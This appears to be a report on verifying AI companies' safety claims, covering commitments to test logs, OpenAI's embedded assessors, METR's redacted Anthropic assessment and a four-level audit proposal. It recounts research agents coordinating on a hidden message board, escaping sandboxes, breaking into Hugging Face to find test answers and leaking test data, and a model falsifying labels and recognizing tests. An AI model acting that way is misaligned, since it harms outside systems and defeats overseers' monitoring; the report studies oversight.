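Transcripts of danger tests may contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm, so developers are unlikely to publish them. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The evaluators would then need to know that the developer had not edited the transcripts beforehand.

A developer can publish the hash of a run log on the day of the test and keep the log itself private. Changing one character of a file gives it a completely different hash, so if the developer later shows a verifier an edited log, its hash won't match the published one. Nobody can practically work backward from a hash to the file, but if the entry is short, such as a score from 0 to 100, an outsider could try every number until one gave the right hash. The developer therefore has to add a long random string to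 a short entry before hashing it.

A developer can also combine the hashes of many runs into a single hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree. With 141,006 runs, the developer could disclose any one transcript and prove that it belonged to the original set by supplying about 18 other hashes.

Developers can use the same method to commit to a test plan in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also report whether they recorded this before testing, either publicly or with a credible third party.

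### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A hash shows that a log hasn't changed since the developer hashed it, but the log could have been false from the start. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside secure hardware, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a statement of what ran. The developer could keep its model secret, the verifier could keep its tasks secret, and both could trust that the score came from that model and those tasks.

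They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer too. The security guarantees for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. That is a serious limitation when the developer keeps the chip in its own building.

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on the chip, that a particular model produced a particular answer. However, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query. Twenty runs of a 100-task test, with 50 queries per task, come to 100,000 queries. At 200 seconds each, the proofs would take one machine about 230 days.

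Faster methods provide less certainty. Anchuri and colleagues have the developer commit to the steps of the model's calculation in a Merkle tree, then open a few randomly chosen parts for checking. This takes much less time than a full proof, but a small sample might miss a false step. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes another method that is about 15 times faster than the best full proof it was compared with, but also offers weaker guarantees. Both groups tested their methods on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model far smaller than the ones that raise concerns about dangerous abilities.

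Even a perfect proof would apply to only one run, so a developer could produce valid proofs for all twenty runs and show the verifier only the one that scored 12.

### Looking for runs outside the log

One remedy is to require the developer to register each run with an outsider before it starts. The outsider gives the run a number, and the developer must later supply its log or explain why there isn't one. A result would count as evidence only if the developer had registered the run in advance.

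This rule would stop a developer from benefiting from lucky low scores. The developer could still run the test privately as often as it liked, but a 12 from an unregistered run would not count, and repeating the test would not make a registered run any more likely to score 12. However, the developer could use private runs to learn which prompts or tools make the model perform badly, then register a run that used them. Catching this would take a methodology review.

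A verifier could also look for unregistered runs in the developer's other records, but total spending on computing would reveal little. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. At that price, running a 100-task test twenty times would cost about $3,700, which would be easy to overlook in a large developer's budget, though long hacking tasks can cost much more.

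Records of individual computing jobs would be more useful. The verifier could pick jobs from a list of every one that loaded the model, then ask the developer which were tests and where their logs are. If 19 hidden runs were scattered among 10,000 jobs, a random sample of 200 would have about a 32% chance of including at least one. Searching for jobs that also opened the files containing the hacking tasks would work better, unless the developer had renamed the files or moved them to a computer that the verifier didn't know about.

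An outside organization could host the test environment instead, so that the model had to connect to the host's machines to attempt the tasks. The host would have its own record of every run, like the bank in a financial audit or the operators of Chatbot Arena. Irregular, the company whose environments Anthropic was using when the break-ins occurred, already hosts some tests. But a developer that had seen the tasks could build a copy of the environment and practice on it, so the host would need to reserve some tasks for the official run.

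## OpenAI's outside assessors and the choice of what is tested

Developers usually choose what to test, and even a complete record of their test runs leaves out the tests nobody ran. OpenAI kept much of that choice when it agreed in November 2026 to let four outside groups examine parts of its safety work from inside the company.

### Four groups inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement's descriptions of the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Several of the tasks concern reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

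| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden aims | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data and records, monitoring systems, some of OpenAI's researchers |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that arise during training | The insides of models, using Goodfire's own software |
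| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. This arrangement is better for readers than the one in METR's 2025 review of Anthropic, where the company's answers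 stayed confidential. But if an employee contradicts OpenAI, readers may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

METR has the most freedom to decide what to look for. OpenAI selected the training run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the monitors. Goodfire's work is the furthest from verification because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

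OpenAI usually offers outside assessors payment, which never depends on their results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR and Transluce take no payment. The contract excerpts published with that post required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing and to keep the contract's terms confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now describe the limits they work under, which is an improvement.

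### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce's task is the closest of the four to pure verification. It will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers didn't intend). The main question is whether those tests would reveal a model deceiving people, rather than how often it does so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review starting in early December 2026. The reviewers will work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They can read the models' unedited chain of thought and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and they can try some of Transluce's own tests on the available models. OpenAI provides the computing power and equipment.

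With this material, Transluce could look for deception in transcripts that OpenAI had scored as honest. It could also run one of its own tests on a model and see whether OpenAI's version produces a similar result. Either check would provide stronger evidence than a review of documents alone.

Transluce will see only some of the tests. Suppose OpenAI has 30 alignment tests, three of them badly flawed, and shows Transluce ten. If the ten were picked at random, Transluce would have a 72% chance of seeing at least one flawed test, but if OpenAI picks the ten it trusts most, the chance could be close to zero, even without any dishonesty. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

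The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one. If OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in a more capable internal one, the public report could describe only the success. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of the text and can state whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

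The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce takes a disagreement first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can approach the committee directly. Nobody outside OpenAI and its parent can overrule a refusal. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit business. That count covers the Foundation's whole board, not the committee specifically.

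OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, as METR had with the companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

### Altman's pledge and the pilot's limits

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

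Ten days later OpenAI published four priority areas for assessors and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the areas include the company's safety cases, structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. Another priority is safeguards, including whether they withstand attempts to get around them and stop a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also wants assessors to test how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes, the isolated computers where models run code. The principles give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

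OpenAI expected assessors to take different parts of this work according to their expertise. That is a sensible reason to give each one limited access, but it also means that a problem that spans several parts or falls between them may be no one's responsibility.

Critics compared the November terms with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors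 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims.

The assessors don't claim to have what Altman promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in December that OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Two of the claims Apollo is supposed to assess are that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Evidence from one part of one model's training could disprove the claim about training, but it couldn't establish either claim.

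Access to conversations also affects scope, because outsiders can request a record only if they have some idea that it exists, and employees' messages are one place they might learn of it.

### The Hugging Face incident

Altman made his pledge after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs in May and June for research models that the company did not intend to release. The models worked in sandboxes, with access to an internal service for installing software. On May 12, an agent left a note on that service asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work separately began using the service as a message board, and some found a way to reach the internet through it.

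An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May. When the agents' activity brought down the service in early July, the people leading the response did not understand what the message board meant. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

By July 8 the agents had created a new board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve them looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and over the following days they spread to dozens of its servers. OpenAI's security alarms went off on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

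A model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model meant for the public, played a smaller part, which included copying some private test data into a public dataset. Apollo Research had tested Sol, and its assessment, listed under July 9 in Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. That finding could be correct without indicating what Sol would do alongside the internal model two days later.

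Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is plainly right for the internal model, which had no final version to test because OpenAI didn't intend to release it. OpenAI's later experiments also support the argument. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Suppose it attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs inside the company and 0.1% of runs in the customer version. A tester who ran the customer version 500 times would have about a 61% chance of seeing no attacks.

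Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Access also isn't enough, because OpenAI's own employees saw the early signs about six weeks before the break-in and did not stop it. OpenAI had software that read models' chain of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A verifier might have helped more with a narrower check, such as asking for a list of every training run and test that the software did not cover. That list could have exposed the gap even if the verifier knew nothing about the message board. Since the incident, OpenAI has required this monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools.

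### Risks, tests, versions and dates

A developer can control what a verifier finds by choosing which risks to examine, which tests to use, which versions of the model to test, and when. It may have good reasons for each choice and still leave a danger untested.

The choice of risks did not cause the failure at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The incident involved hacking and loss of control, and happened while the company was testing for hacking.

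ExploitGym measured whether a model could get the hidden answer, and OpenAI's version did not check how the model got it. A verifier could have repeated the test, confirmed the score and found nothing wrong, even if some successes came from cheating. OpenAI needed another test, or a different reading of the same transcripts, to learn whether models would break out of a sandbox when they got stuck.

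The version matters because a model's behavior depends on the software and instructions around it, as the ChatGPT comparison showed. Developers also use models internally long before they release them, and they never release some of them. An outsider who tests only released models will miss the period when a model may have the fewest safeguards and the most access to the developer's own systems.

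Timing also limits what a tester can learn. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol, but in 41% to 51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. If all the falsification happened in runs without such a remark, the rate in those runs would still be only about 0.3%. The larger worry is that Astra may also have recognized tests without writing that it had. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. More time might have let Apollo design tests that were harder to recognize, and earlier testing would have given OpenAI more time to act on a bad result.

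### Taking some of the choices away from the developer

Someone other than the developer could set the list of risks to test for. The four risks in OpenAI's framework match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A fixed list stops a developer from dropping a category after a bad result and lets readers compare companies. But OpenAI could have covered every risk on such a list and still had the Hugging Face incident, because the list does not determine which tests are run, which model versions are tested or when.

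A verifier could have the right to add its own tests. METR's agreement comes close to giving it this right within one training run, and Transluce has a weaker form of it. At OpenAI, the right would have been most useful for the internal research models, but outsiders could have asked to test those only if they knew the models existed. The developer would therefore have to give the verifier a list of every model it was training, testing or using. It could still leave a model off the list, but records of computing jobs might expose the omission.

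Adding tests takes time and computing power, and it turns part of the verifier's job into independent testing. A verifier with six weeks might manage two extra tests. If five plausible dangers had gone untested and one was serious, testing two at random would include the serious one 40% of the time, and the test might still miss it. A verifier that chose well could improve those odds. The right to add tests could also give the developer a reason to test more widely beforehand, since it wouldn't know what the verifier would add.

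Publishing refusals is the easiest remedy and the one Transluce's pilot tries most directly. The pilot's report will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, AEF-1 requires evaluators, among other things, to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. If many evaluators reported their conditions against the same standard, readers could see which developers gave the least access.

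Publishing refusals works only for things the assessor thought to request. Transluce could not have asked for the message board's contents in June without some hint that the board existed. If it had found the board anyway, its current terms would have let it tell the Safety and Security Committee but not publish results on the internal model behind the board.

Assessors also have little bargaining power. Apollo went ahead with the pilot even though it said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It could still decline to reach a conclusion, as it did in February 2026 when it gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI can refuse a request, let the assessor report the refusal and release the model anyway, whereas a public company that withholds evidence from its financial auditor risks having the SEC reject its accounts. A regulator could discourage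 refusals by treating any safety claim that depended on the missing evidence as unverified.

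## METR's public verdict on confidential evidence from Anthropic

While OpenAI's assessors complained mainly about how little they could see, METR saw far more at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 but could publish only part of it. METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because models that help to build their successors could make progress too fast for anyone to oversee. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

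### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

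Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, its own estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. The assessment therefore depends on Anthropic's records and what its staff said.

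Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not blocking a finding it had seen. Readers still don't know how the computing power was divided.

On October 15, with the work nearly finished, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it cannot veto their reports.

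METR's other work for Anthropic that autumn had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. When METR (2026) summarized its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text. METR published these two pieces within three weeks of each other, with the November assessment in between. Readers therefore can't tell from METR's name on a document how much control the company had over it, and have to check the note at the top.

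### How METR measured the speedup

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025. METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public models by using the day when most employees gained access.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
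|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025. At 1.9 times that rate, Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR also found that most of the other methods fit the data about equally well. It suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look larger than it is.

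In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, he writes, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait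 for the training run.

### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its models scored so high on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

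The public statement accurately described Anthropic's best guess. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a factor of two has special importance in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Even a small difference therefore mattered to readers of the August report, who had reason to want to know how close the estimate was to that threshold.

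In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

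Anthropic's August estimate compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR's November estimate compared the present with the past. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. The current rate is about 1.7 times that, so METR's estimate does not prove Anthropic's August statement wrong.

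### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. Under its published approach to transparency, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

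METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

The missing evidence matters most for the question of what caused the speedup, because METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the redactions. On November 28, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below 50%. His argument is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers speed up has good reason to give them more of it. Part of the resulting progress then comes from the extra computing power. In the model he uses, progress in software is proportional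 to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With this formula, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if computing power stays the same, but only about 2.5 times as much if computing power rises by half. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the computing power used for research. METR may have had a good answer in the redacted material, but outsiders can't tell, so they can't settle the disagreement.

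### How much to believe a verdict without its evidence

Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. If METR would report a doubling 90% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, the verdict should raise the reader's estimate to about 82%. Another reader who also starts at 50%, but thinks METR gets such questions right only 60% of the time, should go no higher than 60%. With the redacted evidence, they might have been able to tell which view of METR was right.

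Readers can still check whether the published parts fit together. Cotra estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes more than labor, so researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast. Months of faster progress have used up the easiest discoveries, so the necessary speedup might now be about ten times. This is close to the 12-fold speedup that employees reported in the Slack polls, but other reasonable assumptions would give quite different answers, and the polls are weak evidence.

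METR's disclosures make its verdict more informative than a bare opinion like the one in a SOC 3 report. METR stated that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, so readers know the benchmark index is not its whole case. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that a stronger case exists. He may be right, but METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

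The table of withheld items gives outsiders something specific to ask for. A member of Congress could request the analysis of bottlenecks, for example.

METR also graded its confidence, so readers can use the figure of three to plan for the worst, or consider 1.3 if they are worried about overreacting. If later evidence puts the true figure at 1.1 or 5, people will have reason to trust METR's next estimate less.

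METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous. Such disclosures are most useful when they include the dissenters' own estimates, because a colleague who puts the speedup at 1.3 and one who puts it at 3 would both disagree with the main conclusion but would move a reader's view in opposite directions.

A regulator or board could also read an unredacted copy and state publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. At OpenAI, Transluce's complete report will go to a board committee. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second reader with full access might catch an error METR missed, and the public would no longer depend on one organization's judgment.

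### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. It described the redactions in METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

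The explanation is plausible. A rival that learned how Anthropic gets more out of its computing power could copy the method, which would speed up a race that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR passed on Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, whereas in its earlier sabotage reviews it had judged for itself whether the company's redactions were reasonable.

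Cotra (2026) had argued in September, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. Publication would also let companies learn from one another's safety practices and make it harder for them to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, where a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

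The November assessment fell well short of that standard. METR itself wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This was difficult to avoid because, while learning how Anthropic monitors its models might make competitors safer, learning why its research is going so fast might lead them to speed up too.

One compromise would be to let redactions expire. Methods that give a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and publishing the evidence then would at least let outsiders judge how well METR had interpreted it. But models now help to build their successors, so a year's delay could make the evidence useless for any decision about the models it describes.

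### Whether METR deserves the trust

A few days after Amodei pledged employee-like access in September, Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argued that METR was not, because it was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The first objection is partly about friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The November assessment also disclosed that one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed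 the person's work.

METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so losing Anthropic's goodwill would not bankrupt METR. But under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR cannot do this kind of work without access. METR acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it published the criticism anyway.

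The main finding is a weak test of METR's independence, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to dislike it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. Some investors would presumably welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's view that the July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold was less convenient for Anthropic. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which is also somewhat reassuring. However, evaluators who spend weeks with a company's researchers and share many of their views about AI may come to find the same arguments convincing, even if nobody pressures them.

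Gyges has a good case on staffing. Two and a half people could study one question in eleven weeks, but they could not have supervised the whole company. METR could use its new funding to hire more people, though it would have to find ones who can do the work.

Anthropic also has to trust METR with its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried unsuccessfully to reach METR's internal data in May. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. Having METR's staff work on Anthropic's equipment may reduce this risk, but it also gives Anthropic more control over the evidence.

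### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away. In the United States, a bank generally can't withhold records from examiners either, and their agencies can fine it or order it to change its practices. Anthropic could decide on its own to drop the check of its computing power. It has publicly promised to work with outside evaluators, including by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so withdrawing METR's access would be embarrassing, but METR has no legal power to prevent it.

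The rules on changing jobs differ too. In the United States, a senior examiner generally may not work for a bank within a year of leaving the agency that supervised it, but no such law covers METR's staff.

Bank examiners keep more from the public than METR does, since their reports and ratings are normally confidential. That secrecy is easier to accept because the agency that receives the reports can act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes mostly from what it publishes, and redactions reduce that influence.

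Even examiners with legal powers don't always use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors.

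## A proposal for four levels of audit of AI companies

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on one question, and Transluce plans to spend six weeks on a selection of OpenAI's tests. Readers have no common scale for judging how much to rely on each. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed one with four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a few weeks of testing through an outside interface to permanent monitoring that could catch a company trying to deceive its auditors.

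The proposal has 48 authors, though not all endorse every claim. The first author, Miles Brundage, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024 and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. His co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These groups know from experience what developers will and won't show an outsider, but they would gain influence if companies adopted the plan.

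### Why the audit covers the whole company

In this proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and judges the developer's systems and practices against laws, industry standards and its own policies. Both tasks require information that isn't public. The second can include independent testing, so an audit is broader than verification. Audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by models, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

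An auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has riskier models than the one the auditor examined, such as internal research versions.
- The company changes the setup after the audit, for instance by giving the model a new tool or loosening a filter.
- Parts that are safe separately become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
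- The public product is secure but the stored model isn't. A thief who copied the model could run it without any safeguards.

The Hugging Face break-in six months later, mainly the work of an internal OpenAI model, is a good example of the first problem.

The auditor would also examine the company's computing hardware and its decision-making. If the company can't account for some of its computing power, it may be training a model the auditor hasn't heard of. Interviews can show whether staff follow the release rules or routinely bypass them.

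### What the auditor sees and takes on trust

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Several versions through an interface, with safety filters on or off | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs | Full access to all models and training data | Level 3 access plus tamper-evident records from the hardware |
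| Access to the company | Written statements, some documents, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Level 3 access plus short-notice inspections by several independent teams |
| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat |
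| Deception it could catch | None that is deliberate | Cherry-picked results, but not long-running concealment | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Even fairly small secret training runs and other jobs |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor mostly runs its own tests on one system and reads what the company provides. It would typically conclude that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." Level 1 resembles limited assurance in accounting, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call it an audit.

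At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It also compares what staff say about release decisions with the written policy.

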